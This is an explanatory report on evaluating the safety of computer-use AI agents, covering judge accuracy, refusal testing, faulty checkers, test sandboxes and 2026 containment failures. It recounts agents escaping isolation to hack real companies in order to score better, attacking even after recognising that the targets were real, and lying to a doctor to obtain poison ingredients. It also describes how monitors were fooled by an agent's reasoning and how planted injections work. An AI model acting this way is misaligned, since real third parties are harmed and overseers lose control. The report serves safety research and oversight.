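Fixed rules can also miss whole types of fault. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a checker with eight rules that caught every fault of four types and none of two others. An additional rule, which required steps to occur in a set order, caught all 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool, one of the two missed types. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed. An agent can often do a job properly in more than one order, so a stricter rule may produce both more catches and more false alarms.

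This evidence favours scoring with code when the harm leaves a definite trace and with a judge otherwise. When both apply and disagree, a person should review the run.

### What an F1 score says about a judge

Researchers often summarise a judge's accuracy with a figure called F1. Suppose people reviewed 100 runs and found 20 unsafe. The judge flags 22 runs, 16 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 16 out of 22, or 73%. Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the judge found, 16 out of 20, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

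F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 0.76. The judge missed four unsafe runs and raised six false alarms, so it agreed with the people on 90 of the 100 runs. F1 is lower because it ignores the 74 runs that both the judge and the people called safe, which makes it more informative than the agreement rate when harm is rare. A judge that called every run safe would agree with the people 80% of the time, but its F1 would be zero.

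A benchmark's overall rate of unsafe runs can be nearly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. In the example, the judge labels 22% of runs unsafe, close to the true figure of 20%, because its false alarms roughly cancel out its misses. The errors may not cancel out as closely for the next model, which could behave differently.

Judges that make very different errors can have similar F1 scores. One that flagged 32 runs and caught all 20 unsafe ones would score 0.77, almost the same as the first judge, but a developer worried about missing harm should much prefer it. F1 also depends on which verdict is scored. The first judge would score 0.94 on finding the *safe* runs. When a judge rules on both safety and task success, little can be inferred about one from the F1 for the other.

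*LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that a judge gave the same verdict as human reviewers on 202 of 210 runs, or about 96%. The reviewers had labelled 216 runs, but the comparison leaves out the six on which they disagreed with each other. Those were probably among the harder runs, so the 96% may overstate how reliable the judge is.

A judge can also agree with human reviewers on most runs and still use faulty reasoning on one kind of case. In one validation set in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge matched human reviewers on 91.7% of runs. But it credited one agent with handling sensitive data safely because the agent had never opened the items that contained it. Nothing leaked, but the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled the data if it had opened those items.

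### Refusing, failing and completing

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, built a test around this problem from 700 risky moments in real use of more than 130 phone apps. An agent sees the instruction, the recent steps and the current screen, and chooses the next action. In one case, the user has asked for a song and the app requires a paid subscription before the download. The safe action is to stop and ask, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. The agent may also do something irrelevant, such as scrolling or tapping an empty part of the screen.

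These are the results for five of the eight agents, on the 684 cases that software could score.

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share when it did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

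AutoGLM took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Gemini in 10.4%. Gemini made the safe choice more than three times as often, while AutoGLM usually did nothing relevant, so the rate of unsafe actions alone is not enough to compare their safety. Tang and colleagues also found that irrelevant actions became more common when they removed the agents' view of the screen, which suggests that many come from a lack of ability.

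The same distinction applies to harmful requests. Two agents might each complete 30 out of 100, but the first refuses the other 70, while the second refuses none and fails at 70 because it clicks the wrong buttons. The second agent would become far more dangerous if it got better at clicking.

In CUAHarm, Tian and colleagues ran the same harmful tasks through a command line and a graphical desktop. GPT-5 completed 42% of them with the command line and 21% with the desktop, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 65% to 17%. On the desktop, agents would open an unrelated program by mistake and get stuck in it. A tester who saw only the desktop results could have concluded that Llama was less willing to carry out harmful tasks than it was.

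Testers can separate refusal from inability by giving the agent a harmless version of each task. Tian and colleagues did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, keeping the structure and difficulty of the harmful tasks but removing the malicious purpose. The model's success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%, and it stopped refusing altogether. Refusal therefore explains most of the original failures, and the 17% or so of tasks it still failed are a rough measure of what it couldn't do.

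*SEAM* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs each harmful task with a harmless version. The two differ in a single fact that determines whether the action is harmful. An agent that refuses both hasn't detected the harm, and one that fails at both may lack the skill. The comparison works only if people can tell the versions apart, so two annotators tried a sample of 36 pairs. They would not have carried out any of the harmful versions as asked, and they completed the harmless version in 71 of 72 cases.

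Scores also depend on how testers count repeated runs. Ding and colleagues run each task three times and report a per-scenario rate, which counts a scenario if at least one of its three runs is harmful. They count a task as attempted unless the agent explicitly refuses in all three runs. CUAHarm runs each task once, so its rates are not directly comparable with theirs.

The unsafe rate can also change depending on which runs are counted. *OpenAgentSafety* reports that roughly 35% to 49% of tasks failed before the agent got to the risky part, often because it couldn't log in or download a file, and it excludes those runs from its unsafe rates. If 40 runs in 100 fail early and half of the rest are unsafe, the published rate is 50%, although harm occurred in only 30 of the 100 runs. The 50% figure is a better guide to the agent's judgement, while 30% is a better guide to how often this version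 would cause harm on these tasks.

### When the checking code is wrong

A benchmark can record a failure because its checker or task is faulty. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those runs the agent had done the job but the checker rejected it, and in the other seven the task was broken. For OSWorld alone, 10 of the 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong.

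The mistakes in the tests were often simple. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing because its answer didn't match the expected text. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

Two language models labelled every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning, and two groups of people reviewed 104 hard cases, including every run on which the models disagreed. Between 7.7% and 20.2% of the 104 verdicts were wrong, depending on who did the labelling. The 95% confidence interval for the main figure is also wide, from 10.4% to 22.0%. The audit shows that errors are common enough to matter, but its results can't be used to correct the scores of any one benchmark.

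Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they can't say how often a checker passes a bad run. Two other audits did check passing runs, and their results differed. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), reviewers manually checked every run that an updated OSWorld had scored as a success and found no false passes. They also found about 35 good runs that the scripts had rejected. In one, the agent added a spreadsheet column at D, but the script checked only column C. In another, the agent used the command line, but the script was written for the graphical desktop.

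*Veritas* (2026) describes a more adversarial review of other benchmarks. An AI agent read the checking code and wrote answers designed to expose its faults, and a second agent tried to refute each finding. Of the 158 findings that survived, 91 involved a checker that was too lenient and 29 involved one that was too strict. One checker searched a data-analysis script for five text patterns, and a single line that the computer would never run could match all five. These results are compatible with those of the first review, since a checker can have loopholes that no agent in that review happened to use.

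In a test of harmful requests, "success" means that the agent did the damage, so a checker that rejects an unexpected but effective method makes the agent look safer than it is. Suppose a benchmark records 30 completed harms in 100 tasks. If its checker wrongly rejects completed work as often as in the July 2026 audit (10.7% of recorded failures), about seven of the other 70 runs were also harmful, and the real rate would be about 37%. The audit covered ordinary tasks, so this is only an indication of how large the error could be.

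Broken tasks also make an agent look safer, because it can't do harm through a program that won't open. A checker that counts harm too readily makes the agent look less safe, because it may record harm that never happened. When a test adds a safety check to ordinary work, wrongly marking a job as unfinished makes the agent look less useful but doesn't change its safety score.

These errors can also distort comparisons between models. An agent that solves problems in unusual ways, for example by writing a command instead of clicking through menus, is more likely to do something the checker doesn't recognise. On harmful tasks, it could get a better safety score than a less inventive agent that did the same damage.

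Testers can find some of these faults before publishing by trying the checker on several correct and several wrong solutions, and by running a sample of tasks to make sure that someone can complete them. They should also keep the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the record, one model judge found eight wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found six instead of 10.

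### A synthetic web for testing Chrome

Most of the broken tasks in the audit were on the live web, where search engines had stopped working or required visitors to prove they were human. A live site can also change between two runs and cause a difference in scores that has nothing to do with the agents. Thousands of clicks on live sites during testing may affect real people.

Google built a synthetic web to test auto browse, the feature that lets an agent operate Chrome. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. Every run starts from the same clean state.

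The agent still uses ordinary web addresses. If a user asks for a podcast from YouTube, the agent has to work out that it should go to YouTube's site, and a strange test address in the prompt would reveal that this is a test. Google therefore lets the agent enter the real address in a Chrome browser inside a sandbox. The sandbox intercepts the connection and sends it to a local proxy, a program that serves the simulated site.

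Chrome would normally block the proxy from impersonating websites, because criminals use the same method. Browsers check a site's certificate, a digital proof of identity signed by a trusted authority. Google adds its own authority to those the test browser trusts, and the proxy creates a matching certificate for each site as the agent visits it. Chrome then loads the page without a security warning. An outside attacker would already need administrative control of a user's computer to do this.

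Google uses AI agents to build the sites as well. A person describes what a visitor should be able to do, such as fill a basket, apply a coupon and check out. A research agent turns this into a specification and a builder agent writes the site. Critic agents then click through it in a browser and report faults until the builder has fixed them. The sites need this level of detail because, in Google's experience, an agent often notices when a site feels half-finished and may then behave as though it is in a test.

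Because Google controls the sites, its testers can also plant hostile instructions anywhere an agent might read them, including visible text, images and the hidden labels that describe buttons to screen readers. They can introduce these instructions at any point in a task, then repeat the same attack on the next version of the agent, which would be difficult on a live site.

Tests on a simulated shop are repeatable, but the shop contains only the features and faults that its builders gave it. Real sites have odd layouts, outdated pages and scams that the builders at Google did not anticipate. A synthetic web works well for comparing two versions of an agent under the same conditions, but a good score doesn't show how the agent will cope with a site unlike any in the collection.

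## Keeping agents under test away from real systems

Google's synthetic web keeps an agent away from real sites. A tester who wants to measure an agent's full ability may prefer the real internet, where the agent can read documentation and download tools as a person would, but anything it does there can affect real people. If the letting agency's test desktop had a working mail account, the agent's reply to the made-up plumber would go to whoever owned that address.

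The choice is hardest in cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. Testers tell the agent to break into something, usually with the developer's safeguards switched off. In several such tests in 2026, agents attacked systems unrelated to the exercise.

### The breach at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. An isolated environment can therefore fail to contain a model if the software that isolates it has a flaw.

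Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, noticed it before OpenAI, which was testing the agents. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

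Willison wrote in July that the model was trying to get the solutions to the benchmark it was running. METR concluded a month later that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents attacked a real company to do better on a test.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 runs of cyber evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found three cases, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

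In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reported on September 9 that this search had found the same four cases and no others as severe.

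In all four, the agent was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by the security firm Irregular, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
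| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and a security company's database | Kept reasoning that the internet was simulated, and continued |
| Internal research model | One company's web application | Stopped |
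| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Not yet studied in depth; it attacked after trying and failing to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up. Claude had been told that nothing outside the exercise was reachable, so it had some reason to assume that whatever it found was part of the exercise. One of the made-up companies also shared its name with a real website.

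By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its re-runs. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

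### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with seven models and two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

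Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs affected each other because an agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

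AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation while it ran.

In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also went beyond it in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought this instruction necessary for models with safety training. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

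### Cases that took months to come out

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. OpenAI apologised for the incident and its handling of it.

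TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, puts the delay at 84 days. It says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. By its count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or evaluations between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* mentions a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark.

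Australia now plans to require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. The government has not yet published draft legislation or a starting date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

### How evaluators now contain their tests

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring, and reviewed how it designs evaluations. On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI now requires an active justification for giving agents internet access, which was previously the default in these tests.

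Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused or slowed some training and releases, but neither was stopping. Before resuming outside tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these practices.

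The agent works in a sandbox that has no internet access and connects only to the model itself. Testers verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

Before the run, testers have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. Humans supervise this closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first, and the model must stop and report if it gets out. Testers also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. On a test desktop, this check also catches faults such as a program that won't open, so it makes the scores more reliable as well as improving security.

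One safeguard is to state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends wording these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the machine and the agent can reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

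A live monitor, given the scope of the exercise, checks the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent leaves that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's version blocks the out-of-scope action before it takes effect.

A monitor that relies too heavily on the model's reasoning can fail. When Anthropic tried new after-the-fact monitors on its July cases, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably.

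Isolation also has to keep information about the tester from the agent. In April, AISI reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox and inferred the identity of one of the human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Australia's official guidance for organisations that test AI for cyber work, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 12, 2026), recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends making any credentials short-lived and easy to revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. AISI likewise wrote in October that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

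In mid-October, three US agencies published their own practices for handling incidents. The TechRadar piece criticises their definition of an incident, which excludes actions caused by a planted instruction. Under that definition, an agent that emailed real tenants' records to a stranger because of the plumber's message would not have caused an incident. A broader definition would be better for testers who run prompt-injection tests.

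### Testing without the live internet

In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports. It had found less serious unintended actions on real websites, many of them outside cyber tests. Anthropic must establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable before it restores access, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Meanwhile, it has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. When Anthropic tried its new blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped every one, but they may do less well against behaviour not seen before.

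Simulations can still reveal dangerous behaviour. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models, in tests that did not expose a real project. Such results are hard to interpret if the model detects that the environment is simulated. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

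Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, advise against dismissing those runs as play-acting. In their own simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. A model's remark that it is in a simulation is therefore a weak reason to discount what it does there.

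### What the cases mean for released products

Most customers don't ask these models for a cyberattack, and the products they use have safeguards that the testers had switched off. When Anthropic checked, the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked all three July cases. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work with less supervision, would have blocked two. Anthropic produced these results itself, after it knew what had happened, but they are a good reason not to expect the same attacks from an ordinary desktop assistant.

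The cases are more worrying as evidence about the models. The Claude models in the July cases had their normal safety training, but it did not stop them once the other protections were gone. Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to vetted partners without cyber safeguards, so some customers work under similar conditions. It is preparing separate practices for those partners.

The cases also don't provide a rate of harm for released products. Six runs in 141,006 may understate the rate, because many of those runs may never have had a working connection. AISI's 10 in 122 comes from runs with open access and, in some cases, a faulty task. The rate also depends on the model. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI case from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar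 problems in models from other developers.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Anthropic has since added tests modelled on these incidents, and it expects that other gaps remain.

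## Testing whether the agent refuses harmful requests

The agents in those incidents had been ordered to attack something. A refusal test checks whether an agent declines when a user first asks for something harmful. It is the simplest of the three kinds of test to run, because the tester needs only a list of requests and a machine to try them on. Choosing the requests is harder, because an agent that refuses to "steal these people's bank details" may agree to the same job when the user calls it a records audit, and one that refuses both may also refuse a real auditor's request.

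### Anthropic's desktop test

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) already had a section on malicious computer use. The version of the test that Anthropic ran in July 2026 has 112 tasks. The agent works in a sandbox with tools for both the graphical desktop and the command line. The tasks cover three areas: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, making and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The dishonest employee's request for every tenant's date of birth and account number would belong in the first area.

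In July, with no protections outside the model, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks, Mythos 5 85.71%, Sonnet 5 84.68% and Opus 4.8 81.70%. On average, Opus 5 refused 105 of the 112 tasks and Opus 4.8 refused 91 or 92. Anthropic found that most of the improvement came from tasks involving compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

For Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic averages runs with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the model acts), but for Mythos it uses only runs with thinking. This difference could explain part of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

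The published figure is only a refusal rate. It doesn't show whether Opus 5 finished the seven or so tasks it accepted or got stuck partway through, or how the agent treats honest users.

### Why testers need permitted requests too

Anthropic's Claude Code test also covers false refusals, by pairing 61 malicious prompts with 61 permitted ones. The malicious prompts are requests for things like malware, code for flooding a website with traffic, and software that monitors someone without their consent. The permitted prompts are requests for sensitive but legitimate work, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the results of an authorised security test. Anthropic runs each prompt 10 times (1,220 runs in total) with Claude Code's usual tools and standing instructions but no additional safeguards.

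| Model, July 2026 | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests assisted | Harmful desktop tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Sonnet 5 helped with the smallest share of malicious requests (first column), but it also failed to help with more than 8% of the permitted requests, compared with about 0.2% for Opus 5. If developers sent 10,000 security requests, of which 100 were malicious, Opus 5 would help with 11 of the malicious requests and fail to help about 18 honest users at these rates. Sonnet 5 would help with about eight malicious requests and fail to help about 840 honest users. Some of those users would probably switch to a more permissive tool, so the extra refusals may not prevent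 much harm.

The models also rank differently on the two tests. Opus 5 refused the most on the desktop and the least in Claude Code, though the differences in Claude Code are small. A model's refusal rate in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in the other.

Running each prompt 10 times gives a steadier average for these 61 prompts, but the average doesn't show how acceptances are spread across them. Opus 5 accepted 11% of the malicious runs. It may have accepted about seven of the prompts every time and refused the rest every time, or it may have accepted every prompt about one time in nine. In the second case, someone who tried the same prompt 10 times would have a 69% chance of getting help at least once. Developers could distinguish between these cases if they had the acceptance rate for each scenario.

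The desktop test includes only harmful tasks. Opus 5's refusal rate was 12 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, which may mean that it became better at spotting harm, or that it also started refusing legitimate jobs, such as compiling a tenant's references. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 rarely refused harmless requests in ordinary chat, which makes the second possibility less likely, but chat results are only indirect evidence about a desktop agent.

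### Opus 5.5 and later models

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, refused about 82.6% of harmful computer-use requests, a higher rate than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, which had the lowest refusal rate of the models Anthropic evaluated in September, therefore refused less than about 82.6% of these requests. If Anthropic had not changed the test since July, Opus 5.5's refusal rate was at least 11 percentage points lower than Opus 5's.

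The most likely explanation is that Opus 5.5 is more willing to help in general, since it also helped with more of the permitted security tasks than any other model tested. Anthropic also found a change outside security work, in longer chat conversations, where Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, which resemble tasks in the desktop test.

Refusal rates have gone up and down between releases. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in July, so it had probably declined from Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 had declined too. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic had removed some training on adversarial situations because it was making the model less honest. This is a commentator's guess, but it shows how a developer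 can lower a refusal rate while fixing another problem.

The tests left out some of Opus 5.5's protections. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, and reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. It also describes safeguards covering biology and attempts to copy the model. These subjects don't include fraudulent documents or files about private individuals, so on an ordinary desktop the model's own refusal may be the main protection against them.

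A model's ability to carry out a harmful request matters as much as its willingness. Help Net Security reports that in a test of multi-stage cyber operations with the cyber safeguards off, a pre-release Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. A criminal therefore gains far more when Opus 5.5 accepts a request than when Haiku does, yet Haiku refuses more often.

An almost perfect safety score in chat doesn't guarantee a similar score for an agent. With the standing instructions for Anthropic's chat app, Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones. As an agent, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code and about 82.6% on the desktop. The chat and agent scores aren't directly comparable, because the requests were different and a chatbot can give a harmless answer without refusing.

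Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, uses classifiers outside the model to block requests. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, they blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless. The drop alone can't confirm this, because classifiers that missed more harmful requests would also block fewer requests.

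When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.2, an older Claude model answers instead, as with Opus 5. This gives honest users a weaker answer rather than none, but it also gives dishonest users a second model to persuade. Testers who want to score the whole product therefore have to record what the second model does with the request.

### Whether an accepted request leads to harm

Tian and colleagues' CUAHarm measured completed harm directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59.6% of the harmful tasks and 82.7% of the harmless versions. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the model carried out about 72% of the harm it was capable of, and that its safety training prevented the other 28%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, so the method is more useful today than these figures.

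Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, ran agents on real phones with commercial apps. They counted a task as misuse if its outcome would break one of six laws and regulations, and built their tasks from officially disclosed violations. The tasks cover six categories: harassment, false information, unfair competition (such as fake reviews), content that stirs up social antagonism, fraud, and illegal or regulated activities, including buying drug ingredients.

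The agents were tested in three ways. In the simplest test, the agent received one of 1,381 requests and a picture of the phone's home screen, and chose only its first action. In the second, it worked through recorded screens for 144 tasks, and succeeded at a task only if every step matched the recorded route. In the third, five agents carried out 50 tasks on a real phone. A person reviewed every action before it ran, and when an agent was about to do something harmful, such as sending an abusive comment, the reviewer recorded the tap but blocked it.

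| Agent's model | Refused at the first step (1,381 requests) | Refused on the phone (50 tasks) | Completed on the phone (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The three commercial models refused more often when they ran tasks on the phone than when they were tested only on the first step. Some of the difference may come from the smaller set of tasks, but agents also sometimes started a task and declined partway through. A test that stops after the first action misses these refusals. A late refusal prevents less harm, though, if the agent has already sent three of the five messages.

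The recorded screens gave the same outcome as the real phone in only 109 of 250 comparisons, mostly because agents reached the goal by a route that the recording didn't include. AutoGLM-Phone completed 29.9% of tasks on recorded screens and 96% of the smaller set on a real phone. In 89.6% of cases, the two methods agreed on whether the agent refused. Recorded screens are therefore a reasonable way to count refusals, but they badly underestimate how much harm an agent can do.

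Agents recognised harm more easily when the wording made it obvious, as in a threat. The message that opens a scam can look like any other message. At the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of the harassment tasks but only 5.9% of the false-information tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks and 1.4% of the fraud tasks. On the recorded screens, almost every agent completed more of the fraud tasks than of any other category, because agents are good at sending messages and posting contact details.

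An agent may fail to refuse a request even when it can identify the request as harmful. Sun and colleagues found that GUI-Owl-1.5-8B classified 68.8% of harmful requests as harmful when asked to judge them, but refused none when given the same requests as tasks. The parts of the model associated with safety were much less active when it received a request as a task than when it had to judge one. Increasing this activity restored some refusals.

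The title refers to a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to write a prescription, and ordered and paid for a product that can be used to make a highly toxic substance. A single run can't show how often this happens, and Opus 4.8 isn't among the models in the main comparison. But the agent lied to the doctor without being told to, so an agent that accepts a harmful request may do other harmful things to complete it.

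Some of the tasks are questionable tests of safety. The social antagonism category includes posts that argue against marriage and having children, and posts that show off wealth. In many countries these are ordinary speech, and a model that writes one hasn't obviously made a mistake. Anthropic's tests have a similar limit, since they measure compliance with Anthropic's own Usage Policy. Refusal rates from two testers can differ only because the testers disagree about what an agent should refuse.

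Unlike a commercial model's refusal rate, an open model's describes only how the model behaves as supplied, because anyone who runs it on their own computer can change its instructions or retrain it. GUI-Owl runs on a single consumer graphics card and took 58 seconds per task on average, compared with 78 seconds for a person doing the phone tasks by hand. When someone runs it this way, no company is in a position to notice that it has been running for hours.

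### OpenAI's agents

Operator refused 97% of harmful agent tasks, a higher rate than any Claude agent above, but the tasks included buying illicit goods, where the harm is more or less obvious from the request. Its 45% false-refusal rate was measured in chat, so the two rates can't be read together like those in the Claude Code test.

Tenten reports that OpenAI runs its computer-use safety evaluation with and without the Auto-Review safeguard, which lets it separate what a newer model prevents from what the product prevents. Anthropic's desktop test measures only what the model prevents.

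In two outside studies, GPT-5 completed 42% of CUAHarm's tasks with a command line, while GPT-5.4 completed only 6% of the phone tasks, by far the lowest rate of the five agents in that study. The difference may reflect better safety training in the later model, but the comparison can't establish how much OpenAI improved because many CUAHarm tasks are technical, such as disabling a firewall, while most of the phone tasks involve messages and posts. Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2.

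### Disguised and divided requests

All these tests are open to the objection that a person who wants help with a crime doesn't have to ask for it plainly. The employee at the letting agency could ask for a spreadsheet of tenants' birth dates and account numbers, then ask the agent to tidy the columns, and then ask it to email the file to "our new accountant". Each request is normal office work, so an agent that always refuses the blunt version might still carry out all three.

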